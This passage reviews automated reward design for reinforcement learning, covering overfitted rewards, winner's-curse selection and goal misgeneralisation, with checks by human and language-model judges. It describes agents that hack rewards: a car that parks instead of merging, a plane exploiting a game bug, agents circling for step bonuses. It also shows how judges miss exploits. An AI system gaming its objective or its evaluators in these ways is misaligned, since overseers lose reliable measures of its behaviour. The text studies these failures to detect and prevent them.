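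Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, most of them doctoral students, an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the hunger and thirst task. Participants had to train at least three agents, and those whose final choice ranked in the top ten earned a bonus. On average they tried 4.1 rewards. All but one participant added to the reward, for instance by penalising thirst, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the goal function directly.

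Booth and colleagues counted a person as having overfit their reward if one they had tried and rejected did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and whose final reward worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had overfit. One participant rejected a reward that averaged 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031. The definition is generous, since a single algorithm is enough, and the figure was 46 per cent when Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead.

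They also checked whether the best policy under each submitted reward did the task as well as the best policy under the goal function. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47 per cent did, so more than half of the participants had submitted a reward that was wrong for at least some layouts. One of these rewards gave 0.3 for every step the agent spent hungry but not thirsty, and its best policy was to stay at the water and drink for ever.

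Booth and colleagues blame the common habit of scoring states by how good they are without considering how rewards add up over time. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match, but only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. Small rewards collected repeatedly in an acceptable state can outweigh a large one for a good state that is hard to reach.

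The overfitting result carries over to automatic search, because a search that trains every candidate with the same algorithm does not measure how well the rewards work with other algorithms. The 53 per cent figure does not carry over directly. A language model may well propose a reward that teaches an agent to stay at the water, but the agent would eat nothing, so selection would drop the reward. Checking whether a reward's best policy is correct is also the wrong test for evolved rewards, since a reward that fails it can still be the most useful one for a learner with limited time.

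The difference between layouts does carry over. There are 12 ways to place food and water in different corners, and four of them use opposite corners, which is the hard case. If a search trains each candidate once in a random layout, about two thirds of the candidates never face the hard case. With three training runs per candidate, the chance of missing it is still $(2/3)^3$, or about 30 per cent.

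### Which design choices help

The methods that search for rewards may have a similar problem, since each paper tests its own ideas with its own learner and tasks. The 30 design choices that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested came partly from such papers and were partly new. The researchers switched each one on in up to three methods and ran each combination on nine tasks with five seeds. These four clearly raised scores:

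- testing the checkpoint with the highest return on the candidate reward
- giving the language model a summary of the results instead of the full feedback
- including the last four turns of the search in the prompt
- ranking candidates by task success

Several ways of selecting candidates had no clear benefit, including keeping 16 survivors, choosing among candidates from all rounds, and scoring each run by its best checkpoint. Some may still help a little, because nine tasks are too few to detect a small effect. The four successes are the best of 30 noisy results. If a "clear" benefit is one whose 95 per cent confidence interval lies above zero, chance alone would produce about 0.75 successes among the 30, so luck is unlikely to explain all four.

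In the same study, the researchers then tried 24 combinations of design choices on four tasks and stopped at one that beat its starting point by 0.21. Part of that gain could be due to the winner's curse, so they ranked all the methods again without the seven tasks used in development. The new method and a variant of it still took the first two places.

### What more reliable selection costs

The standard search in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trains its 40 candidates with one seed each, over five rounds. Training every candidate with several seeds and averaging the scores divides the standard deviation of the error by the square root of the number of seeds. Under the earlier assumptions, with equally good candidates and an error of 0.10 per run, the options compare as follows:

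| Procedure | Training runs | Amount by which the winner looks better than it is |
|---|---|---|
| 40 candidates, one seed each | 40 | 0.22 |
| 40 candidates, three seeds each | 120 | 0.12 |
| 40 candidates, five seeds each | 200 | 0.10 |
| 8 candidates, five seeds each | 40 | 0.06 |
| 40 candidates, one seed each, then the top four with ten fresh seeds each | 80 | 0.03 |

The fourth option gives a less inflated score than the first for the same number of training runs, but not necessarily a better reward. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best-scoring of 40 candidates with one seed each has a true quality about 0.15 above average. The best-scoring of eight with five seeds each is only 0.13 above average, because the search tried fewer rewards. If the error per run is 0.20, the search with eight candidates does slightly better, at 0.11 above average compared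 with 0.10 for the search with 40.

Experiments on tuning the settings of learning algorithms show a similar limit. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) found that using more seeds helped on some tasks, but that using more than three generally gave worse results on new seeds. Using a single fixed seed for every candidate, which may seem fairer, lets the search adapt to that seed. In *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017), tuning a program that solves logic problems on one seed gave the best results on that seed, but they did not carry over to others.

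Fresh seeds for the finalists are therefore usually the best use of extra runs. The finalists' old scores helped to select them, so the search discards those scores and compares only the new ones. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* reports one task in which the best settings found by one tuning method did more than four times worse on new seeds. A designer who only wants an unbiased score for the winner can retrain it alone with five fresh seeds, for 45 runs in total.

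Fresh seeds can't correct errors in the goal function. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a decision looks close to optimal but achieves nothing. The evaluation misses the failure because it relies on the same wrong model used to choose the decision, even though it uses separate data. Similarly, a robot that throws its package in every run will score well on every seed.

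The remaining choice is when to replace the incumbent, the best reward so far. If any reward with a higher score replaces it, some replacements will be worse. Suppose a mutated reward is really 0.10 worse than the incumbent and the comparison has a standard error of 0.10. The search will accept the mutated reward 16 per cent of the time. When it does, the mutated reward will appear about 0.05 better on average, according to a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

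Requiring a clear margin prevents most of these mistakes. Two standard errors is a common choice, which means a margin of 0.28 with one seed per reward or 0.13 with five. The margin requires no extra training runs, but the search will reject real improvements that are smaller than it. Because the incumbent won an earlier round, its score is also likely to be too high. Retraining the incumbent with a fresh seed in each of the four later rounds raises the total from 40 runs to 44 and makes a lucky reward less likely to keep its place against better ones.

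## Using an evolved reward with more training, a stronger learner or a new environment

A search scores each reward using one kind of learner, a fixed amount of training, and environments that the designer chose. The designer may then use the winning reward to train a larger network, or a robot for a different building. The search didn't test those uses. The reward may work just as well there, but each change can bring out behaviour that never appeared during selection.

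### More training

Suppose a robot has to reach a target, and the goal function is the share of test runs in which it gets there. A candidate reward gives 1 for reaching the target, which ends the episode, and 0.05 for every step the robot stands next to it. The discount factor is 0.99. Once the robot is next to the target, it can earn 1 by going straight to it. If it stays where it is for ever, it earns

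$$0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{0.05}{1 - 0.99} = 5.$$

If it waits $n$ steps before going to the target, its return is $5 - 4 \times 0.99^n$, which increases with $n$. The policy with the highest return therefore never reaches the target.

An agent can take a long time to discover this. Suppose it uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and chooses at random between waiting and going to the target on 10 per cent of steps. It has learned that going to the target is worth 1, but its estimate for waiting is still 0, so it waits only when it picks waiting at random, on 5 per cent of steps. Each time it waits, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 0.05 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04. After $k$ waits the estimate is $1.04(1 - 0.9^k)$, which first exceeds 1 when $k$ is 31. The agent waits about once in 19 episodes, so 31 waits take about 590 episodes on average.

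If the search trains each agent for 300 episodes, the agent will have waited about 16 times, and its estimated value of waiting will be about 0.85. In the test it goes straight to the target every time, so the reward gets a perfect score. After 1,000 episodes with the same reward, nearly every agent would stand next to the target until the test ended.

A short search might even select this reward over a safe one. With a bonus of 0.005, waiting for ever would be worth only 0.5, so a fully trained robot would go to the target. But if the smaller bonus helps beginners less, agents trained with it may succeed less often after 300 episodes, and the search will then drop it. The larger bonus is faulty for a learner with a discount factor of 0.99 but not for one with 0.9, because waiting is then worth only 0.5.

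A designer who knew about the problem could keep the bonus below 0.01 per step or make it potential-based. With a potential of 1 next to the target and 0 elsewhere, the robot gains 0.99 when it arrives next to the target and loses 0.01 for each further step it waits there. When it moves to the target, it loses 1 and collects the ordinary reward of 1. From the position next to the target, waiting forever therefore gives a discounted total of −1, while going straight to the target gives 0.

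The waiting robot is hypothetical, but Sorg recorded a related effect in his experiment with worms and fish. The best reward for a lifetime of 25,000 steps favours worms, while the best for 26,000 steps favours fish. Sorg compared the learning curves of agents trained on each. The worm agent soon settled at the worms, while the fish agent learned more slowly but had overtaken it by step 26,000. Unlike the waiting robot's behaviour, the worm agent's never got worse. Its goal score kept rising, so a designer who looked at that agent alone would have had no reason to suspect the reward.

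In another experiment, extra training did lower performance on the intended goal. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river. The true reward favoured long survival and smooth movement, but the training reward penalised jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose at first, but with more training the true reward fell while the training reward kept rising.

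### A stronger learner

A stronger learner can carry out policies that the learner in the search could not. Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to a set of policies, so the same pair of rewards can be unhackable for a weak agent and hackable for a strong one. In their cleaning example, suppose the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, and the evolved reward gives 1, 1 and 1.5. A slow robot that can clean only one room per battery charge cleans the kitchen, as the owner would choose. A faster robot still needs a full charge for the kitchen, but can clean both the attic and the bedroom on one charge. It earns 2 for those rooms instead of 1.5 for the kitchen, so it stops cleaning the kitchen, and the value to the owner falls from 3 to 2.5.

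Pan and colleagues looked for this effect in traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards by hand, each flawed in a known way, trained agents on them and scored the agents on the true reward. They measured an agent's strength mainly by the size of its neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. As agents got stronger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of them, it fell abruptly at some network size, as the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

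The clearest case involves cars merging onto a highway. The true reward depended on average commute time, but the proxy used average speed instead. Small networks slowed the highway traffic slightly and merged, while larger ones stopped the car they controlled so that it never merged. In a made-up example, if 20 cars all travel at 25 metres per second after a merge, their average speed is 25. If one car stays parked and never arrives while the other 19 travel at 28, the average rises to 26.6.

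Making the agent stronger in other ways had similar effects in some tasks. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the epidemic task, they gave the agent better information by increasing random testing for infection, and the true reward fell slightly.

The count of five depends partly on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, and larger networks reduced the patient's health risk further but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of 1,350 dollars for an emergency visit and 0.32 dollars for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, but a patient who could afford it might well prefer it. By contrast, one Riverraid proxy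 rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points in the game. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while time went on.

Checking that a proxy reward correlates with the true one does not reliably rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 test runs, for policies early in training and for fully trained ones. It was usually strongly positive, even for some proxies that led to reward hacking, and was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy. So an evolved reward that agrees closely with the goal score among the agents in the search can still fail with a larger network.

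Whether anyone would notice the parked car depends on the goal function. If a search scored the merging cars on commute time, testing the larger network once would reveal the problem, but if it scored them on average speed, the parked car would look like an improvement because it would raise the score. A stronger learner can expose a flaw in the evolved reward, but it can also better exploit a flaw in the goal function.

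Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies without using the true reward by comparing each policy's choices with those of a trusted policy, usually from a smaller network, in the same situations. They measured how often a detector ranked a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The best detector for each of five tasks scored between 71 and 89 per cent, but every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, so a designer wouldn't know in advance which one to trust.

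Another approach is to limit the learner. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for doing this to reduce the risk from a flawed objective. One is quantilisation, which picks a random policy from the best few per cent instead of the top one. Suppose 1,000 policies include a single exploit, and it has the highest score. Picking the top policy always selects the exploit, while picking at random from the best 100 selects it 1 per cent of the time. This lowers the average score, and it helps little if most of the best 100 are exploits. In a reward search, a simpler limit is to keep the policy that the search has already trained and tested, and forgo any improvement a larger network might have brought.

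### A new environment

Suppose the search trained robots to carry cups in a building where every table stood by a window. One evolved reward gives credit for moving towards the brightest part of the room, and another for reaching a table. Robots trained on either reward learn to head for the window. In a new building, where the table stands in a dark corner, both robots go to the window and deliver nothing, for different reasons:

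| Evolved reward | Return on it in the new building | Goal score | Effect of more training there |
|---|---|---|---|
| for moving towards light | high | low | the robot keeps going to the window |
| for reaching a table | low | low | the robot can learn to find the table |

In the first row, the reward no longer tracks the goal. In the second, the reward is still right, but the policy pursues something that was correlated with the reward during training. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralisation. The designer can tell the two apart by comparing the return on the evolved reward with the goal score. A low return alone doesn't prove goal misgeneralisation, since the robot's wheels might be slipping on a new floor. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) therefore also requires the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting.

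The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end, even though a designer reading the reward would find no mistake in it.

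Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner during training still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line were tested with a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In a third game, agents collected keys and received a reward for each chest they opened. Training levels had two chests for every key. When tested with two keys for every chest, agents usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although they needed only half the keys.

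A more capable agent isn't necessarily safer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its surroundings and a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is biased, a better model of the surroundings makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

Later work has proposed remedies. *CoinRun* (2023) has the agent learn several hypotheses about the reward. "Touch the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" both fit the original levels, and a system that keeps both could at least detect that they conflict when the coin moves. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses feedback from a language model, which may have learned from human writing that the coin is the more likely goal.

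Reward search can turn the second kind of failure into the first. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback. The same qualities help a candidate reward win a search. In CoinRun, a reward for every step to the right would guide an untrained agent better than a reward of 10 for reaching a coin at the far end. If the coin were always there, agents trained on the step reward could collect just as many coins or more. The shortcut would be part of the reward itself, so further training on levels with moved coins would not remove it.

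### Evolved rewards in changing environments

Some evolved rewards do survive large changes. In *Valency for adaptive homeostatic agents*, Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues (2005) simulated agents with one or two internal needs, such as energy, that ran down over time. Each action raised, lowered or did not change a need's level. "Valency" meant how good or bad an agent judges an action's result to be. In one version, agents inherited a reward function for changes in their internal state and used Q-learning to find out which actions to take. In another, they inherited the values of the actions directly and did not learn.

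To test adaptation, the researchers reversed the effects of the actions in every generation, so that an action that had raised a need now lowered it. The populations with inherited rewards kept producing agents with the highest possible score, because a reward for a higher energy level remains correct whichever action raises it. The populations with inherited action values did not, because an inherited preference for a particular action becomes harmful when the action's effect is reversed. Even when the reversal came only once in 600 generations, their scores dropped suddenly at each reversal.

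The conditions favoured the evolved rewards, though. Each generation learned from scratch, with at least 10,000 rounds of practice before its test, and the actions never changed during a lifetime. The goal, a full level on every need, also stayed the same. The experiment therefore supports reusing a reward when the way to reach the goal changes and there is time to retrain. It doesn't show how an already trained policy would behave after the change.

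Damoulas and colleagues also describe how a bad reward can survive selection. Ackley and Littman had found that organisms born with good behaviour could carry a badly adapted learning network, because they survived without having to learn that behaviour. An engineer could create the same situation in a reward search by starting training for every candidate reward from a policy that already avoids obstacles. All the candidates would score well on avoidance, including those from which a robot would never have learned it, and the problem would appear only when someone trained a new robot from scratch.

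An error in a reward can also be harmless until the environment changes. Kanagawa and Doya found that rewards for poisonous food evolved less stably than rewards for normal food. In their simulation, a piece of normal food provided 1 unit of energy and a piece of poison removed 0.4. Ignoring the energy used for living and moving, an agent that inherited a positive reward for poison would still gain energy if it ate fewer than 2.5 pieces of poison for each piece of normal food. In a world with a higher ratio of poison to food, the same reward would train agents to starve. Each agent's reward was fixed at birth, so only later generations could correct it.

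Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, let rewards change faster. His simulated creatures inherited a set of reward weights and an expectation of how much reward each would bring. They updated both from experience and passed the updated versions on to their offspring. The population gave up a behaviour that it had initially rewarded but turned out to be harmful, and it responded suitably to new objects. Mutation and selection alone do not explain these results, because offspring also inherited what their parents had learned.

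Bailey deliberately used no fixed measure of success, arguing that an ecosystem has no unique one. That suits a study of creatures that only have to survive. An engineer who let a robot's reward change in this way would also have to keep it tied to the robot's task, because a delivery robot, for example, could preserve its battery without delivering anything.

### The comparison with biological evolution

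Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with people, who tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. Evolution favoured a taste for rich food because eating it generally helped people survive and reproduce in the environments where the taste evolved. Where rich food is plentiful, the same taste can lead people to overeat. This resembles the reward for moving towards light in the cup-carrying robot example, because the taste no longer tracks survival and a person who overeats is following it accurately.

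The comparison stops there, because biological evolution has no designer and no intended task. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* points out that nature's fitness function is not defined anywhere but emerges from which replicators survive and reproduce. A couple who choose not to have children have not failed at a task that anyone set them. Biology can therefore illustrate how pursuing an inherited reward can stop serving the fitness it was selected for, but it has no counterpart to a goal function that fails to capture what its designer wanted.

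### What wider tests can repair, and at what cost

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels, agents missed it much less often, and more randomisation helped further. Agents in the maze needed more variation. They continued to rely on the cheese's location until it could appear anywhere within quite a large region around the top right corner. The variation also has to involve the right feature. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout, which taught agents to get past obstacles but not to look for the coin.

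A reward search needs variety in its tests as well as in its training. Suppose one candidate rewards touching the coin and another rewards moving right, and the policies trained on them both handle the ordinary levels perfectly. If the coin has moved in 2 per cent of the test levels, the first policy scores up to 1.00 and the second at least 0.98. Random variation between training runs can easily hide a difference of 0.02. The designer can reveal it by scoring the levels with moved coins separately and ranking each reward by the worse of its two scores. This takes more test episodes but no extra training.

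Testing a reward with more training or in a new environment is more expensive. For a search with 40 candidates, the extra cost, measured in training runs of the search's usual length, would be:

| Additional test | Extra runs |
|---|---|
| Train all 40 candidates ten times as long | 360 |
| Retrain the top four, ten times as long | 40 |
| Retrain the top four in five new environments | 20 |
| Repeat the search after the environment changes | 40 |

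Retraining only the top four candidates would still reveal the waiting robot, and would take little more than a tenth of the compute needed to train every candidate longer. But it finds a replacement only if one of the four is sound. If large bonuses help learners early in training, all four finalists may have one, in which case the designer has to resume the search with longer training. A larger network increases the compute needed for every run, so the designer may have enough to train only one or two finalists at full size.

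A reward selected to work in several environments may also train a robot more slowly in each one than a reward evolved for that environment alone. The tests cover only the differences the designer thought to include. A search that moves the table around the room but always keeps the lights on does not test whether the reward works for a robot in the dark.

Continued selection can handle some unforeseen changes. The designer keeps scoring robots on the goal function while they are in use, and starts a new search when the scores fall. This requires a goal score available outside the simulator, and Pan and colleagues note that in applications such as traffic control and epidemic policy, the true reward may be visible only occasionally or not at all. The new search also takes time, during which the robots either keep working with the old reward or stop. If the search uses real robots, some of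 them will train on bad candidate rewards and cause real collisions and spills.

A new search with the same goal function will also keep the same exploits. Robots that throw their packages may still score well in a new warehouse, so the drop in scores that should trigger a new search never happens.

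## Checking the winner with people, models and tests

A search's own score can't show that the winning reward teaches the intended task, so the designer needs other evidence. A person or a model can act as a judge, watching the trained agent and rating its behaviour. The judge may rate the agent down for throwing a package even if the goal function counts only deliveries. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the search used the judge's ratings to choose the reward.

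If a judge's ratings decide which rewards survive, those ratings are the goal function. Selection then favours any reward that leads to a high rating, including one whose agent only looks right on video. If the judge is used only after the search ends, its rating of the winner is an independent, held-out check.

Suppose a judge fails to recognise one exploit in ten, and all 40 candidates in a search teach different exploits. A judge who sees only the winner has a 10 per cent chance of passing it. A judge who rates all 40 passes about four, and the chance of passing at least one is $1 - 0.9^{40}$, or 98.5 per cent. If any pass, the search keeps a reward that the judge got wrong. This calculation assumes the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge who can't see something, such as the temperature of a motor, will miss it whether rating every candidate or only the winner.

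### Judges inside the search

Some tasks have no convincing goal function. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that anyone who could write a good measure of driving could probably write a good reward for it too. They therefore used people's preferences as the goal function in three simulated tasks: driving a car, running as a humanoid, and opening a door with a robot hand.

In each of seven generations, GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards and the inner loop trained a policy on each. Ten evaluators then each compared 20 pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds. For every pair, they chose the better video or declared a tie, and ticked boxes for what was satisfactory and what needed work. The ticked comments went into GPT-4's next prompt.

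The preferences became scores through the Elo system, best known from chess. Every policy starts with a rating of 1,500. If policies A and B have ratings $q_A$ and $q_B$, the expected result for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(q_B - q_A)/400}}.$$

After the comparison, A's rating changes by $32\,(f - E_A)$, where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $E_A$ is A's expected result. A policy rated 1,600 has an expected result of 0.76 against one rated 1,400, so it gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss. The search divides the rewards into groups and admits a new reward to a group if its rating is at least the group's average.

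Hazra and colleagues then showed the best policies to new evaluators who had taken no part in the selection. Their preferences led to these ratings:

| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1,586 | – | – |
| REvolve, people's preferences | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| REvolve, hand-written goal function | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
| Eureka, people's preferences | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
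| Eureka, hand-written goal function | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
| Reward written by experts | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

With either search method, using people's preferences led to a higher rating than using the hand-written goal function. For REvolve the difference was 46 to 72 Elo points, which means that evaluators would prefer the policy trained using people's preferences in 57 to 60 per cent of comparisons, counting a tie as half. This modest gain comes from only two seeds, and it may be partly due to the written comments, which the versions with a hand-written goal function did not have. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also ran REvolve but ranked its candidates by benchmark scores, so it doesn't test the benefit of using people's preferences.

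The new evaluators are a held-out check, but they watched the same kind of video as the first group. If a policy drove well for 40 seconds and then crashed, both groups could miss the crash.

RDA, which Lee and colleagues compared with Eureka on the package task, uses GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks, seven for the package task. It watches several runs of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. The reward with the highest average score wins the round, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise both the reward and the list of subtasks.

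In one round, the humanoid moved the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 scored the policy 0.5 for placing both hands on the box and rewrote the reward so that moving the box earned credit only while both hands touched it. The policy had a perfect success rate, so ranking rewards by success alone would have given no reason to change the reward.

On this task, RDA's rating for following the instruction (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search, while Eureka scored 0.28. Across all four HumanoidBench tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47. Lee and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on two tasks. Adding video analysis without the subtasks raised the rating from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate from 55 to 83 per cent.

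GPT-4.1, which gave these ratings, took no part in selection. But it rated the same kind of video against the same instruction as GPT-5, so both models might well overrate the same behaviour. Averaging the subtask scores can also hide a failure. A policy that scores 1 on six subtasks and 0 on the seventh averages 0.86 and outranks a policy that scores 0.8 on all seven, even if the failed subtask is the one about pushing gently.

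### How well people and models judge videos

The human study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* was small, but it gives some idea of how far to trust such ratings. Its two raters both judged 24 of the clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. Their rank correlation was 0.83 on completion and 0.54 on naturalness. Raters also saw some clips twice without warning, and a rater's two ratings of the same clip correlated at 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness. So part of the disagreement about naturalness comes from raters' own inconsistency. All four figures are rough because there were so few shared clips.

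Agreement between the raters and the benchmark score varied widely between suites of tasks:

| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, the raters were too generous. The robot arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark scored hopping and rocking too highly. When a judge and a score disagree, the designer therefore has to find out which one is wrong. The 95 per cent intervals for these two correlations are wide, at 0.00 to 0.76 and 0.04 to 0.47.

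The study also tested a model judge, Claude Opus 5, by measuring how far its completion ratings were from the benchmark score on a scale from 0 to 1. The human raters were off by an average of about 0.23, whether the policy scored low, medium or high. The model did about as well as the people on low-scoring policies and slightly better on medium ones, but on high-scoring policies its error almost doubled, to about 0.42. Late in a search, most candidates score well and the search depends on small differences between them, so a judge with this weakness has trouble separating them.

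Some of that error may come from reasonable ratings. If the model gave a low rating to a humanoid that got a high score by hopping, the comparison would count this as a mistake. The human raters' error did not grow in the same way, though, so this probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

A model judge also receives less information than a person watching the full video. In the study's searches, it was given 20 still frames from each run, or about one every 50 steps in a 1,000-step run. A dangerous push lasting 10 steps would then have about a one in five chance of appearing in any frame. In some clips the camera angle hid the outcome, and the model rated them anyway. People noticed the problem and rendered the clips again. The paper recommends giving a judge the measurements it needs, such as the robot's speed when the task is about speed.

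Asking human raters how confident they are helps only a little in finding their mistakes. Their high-confidence ratings were closest to the benchmark score, with an average error of 0.19, but medium-confidence ratings had a larger error (0.32) than low-confidence ones (0.27), with overlapping intervals. A designer who rechecks only the low-confidence ratings may therefore miss many mistakes.

Imperfect judges can still be useful inside a search. The study's two new methods, which took the first two places overall, differ only in how they rank candidates. The winner uses the reference reward. The runner-up uses the model judge and has no access to the benchmark score during its search. But neither method consistently produced policies that were both successful and natural on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The judge in these searches rated only completion, so selection did not favour natural movement.

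### A checking procedure

A designer can combine judges with other tests, starting with those that need no new training. It helps to define a bad result before seeing any results, because a designer can easily justify accepting a reward that took 40 training runs to find.

1. Read the reward's code and work out what an agent could earn from each term without doing the task. This can reveal first-level hacking, in which the agent exploits the evolved reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, describe a language model's reward for a game in which the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps in any direction earned 1. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal about 5 per cent of the time. A bad result is a bonus that the agent can collect for ever, or a term with no connection to the task.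 An unfamiliar term isn't enough to reject a reward, since the best reward for a hungry agent can include a penalty for thirst, but it suggests what to test next.

2. Write simple policies by hand that try to score without doing the task. A walking robot could stand still, fall forwards, rock in place or hop, as in the scripts that earned high scores on HumanoidBench. This reveals second-level hacking, in which the flaw is in the goal function. A bad result is a script that scores nearly as well as the winner. The designer should also calculate each script's return on the evolved reward, because a high return with a low goal score points to a first-level problem. If every script fails, that rules out only the exploits the designer thought of.

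3. Measure quantities that the goal function leaves out, such as the greatest force, the energy used, the direction the robot faces and the time it spends off balance. This reveals missing requirements. A bad result is a value far outside what a careful person or a hand-written controller would produce. The designer can also compare the winners of successive rounds. If the greatest force rises from 1 to 3 kilonewtons while the goal score rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the search may be gaining its score by pushing harder.

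4. Retrain from scratch with fresh seeds, another learning algorithm, a longer training budget and changed environments. This can reveal a lucky score, a reward that suits only one learner, or an exploit that takes time to learn. The obvious bad result is a large drop in the goal score. The designer should also repeat the measurements from the third check, because a goal score that stays high while forces or falls increase points to a flaw in the goal function.

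5. Watch the runs with the highest scores, including those from the retrained agents. This can reveal exploits that nobody expected and so nobody measured. The viewers should see several camera angles and should not know the scores. A bad result is behaviour that they agree is not the task. If an exploit appears in 10 per cent of a policy's runs, watching 20 of them gives an 88 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

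The fourth check should include more than the score, because a score can hide frequent failures. Hazra and colleagues, for example, retrained a car on their best reward in a simulator with heavier traffic. It scored 0.68 on the hand-written goal function, not far below a human driver's 0.75. But the human driver completed all 1,000 steps, while the car lasted 135 on average before the simulator ended the run for a collision or speeding. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the car's vision network sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, so the reward may not be at fault.

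### Warnings from training statistics

Wang and colleagues tried to automate part of this checking. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for small grid worlds, and a program trained an agent on each reward for 500 episodes. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded in fewer than 20 per cent of episodes, the program flagged possible reward hacking. If the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10 per cent, it flagged that the reward might be too weak to guide the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 then revised the reward, in up to three rounds.

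They tested this most thoroughly on the game with the key and the door and on a task called KeyCorridor, with about ten seeds for each method:

| What the agent learned from | Success, key and door | Success, KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| The game's own reward for success | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| The model's first reward | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| A reward revised using only the training numbers | 68.6% | 11.5% |
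| A reward revised using the numbers and a fixed list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| A reward revised using the numbers, the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Much of the improvement seems to have come from the fixed list. The warnings added 10 points on one task and 16 on the other, but the results varied so much between seeds that chance could explain both differences. In a stricter comparison on the same two tasks, Wang and colleagues gave each of three language models the list when it wrote its first reward. Revision raised the average success rate in five of the six model-task combinations and lowered it in the sixth, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

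The clearest false warnings came from two simulated running robots. Those tasks have no success flag, so the program recorded a success rate of zero, while the average reward was about 2,000. The program warned of reward hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful reward terms. On Hopper, one of the two robots, the method reached an average return of 525, while an agent trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes reached 882. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning rule with one triggered by a falling or stagnant return, which stopped the false warnings but did not clearly improve the results.

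They also suspect false warnings on KeyCorridor, where removing the hacking rule raised success from 71 to 100 per cent. An agent that has learned to pick up a key and open a door, for a reward of 0.3 each, gets 0.6 per episode without ever finishing the task, so the rule could flag an agent that is still learning as hacking. But the removal experiment had only three seeds, and another experiment gives evidence against this explanation. Lowering the reward threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, which should lead to more warnings, raised average success from 53 to 74 per cent, while raising the threshold to 1.0 lowered success to 48 per cent. With at most five seeds per setting and very large variation, neither experiment settles the question.

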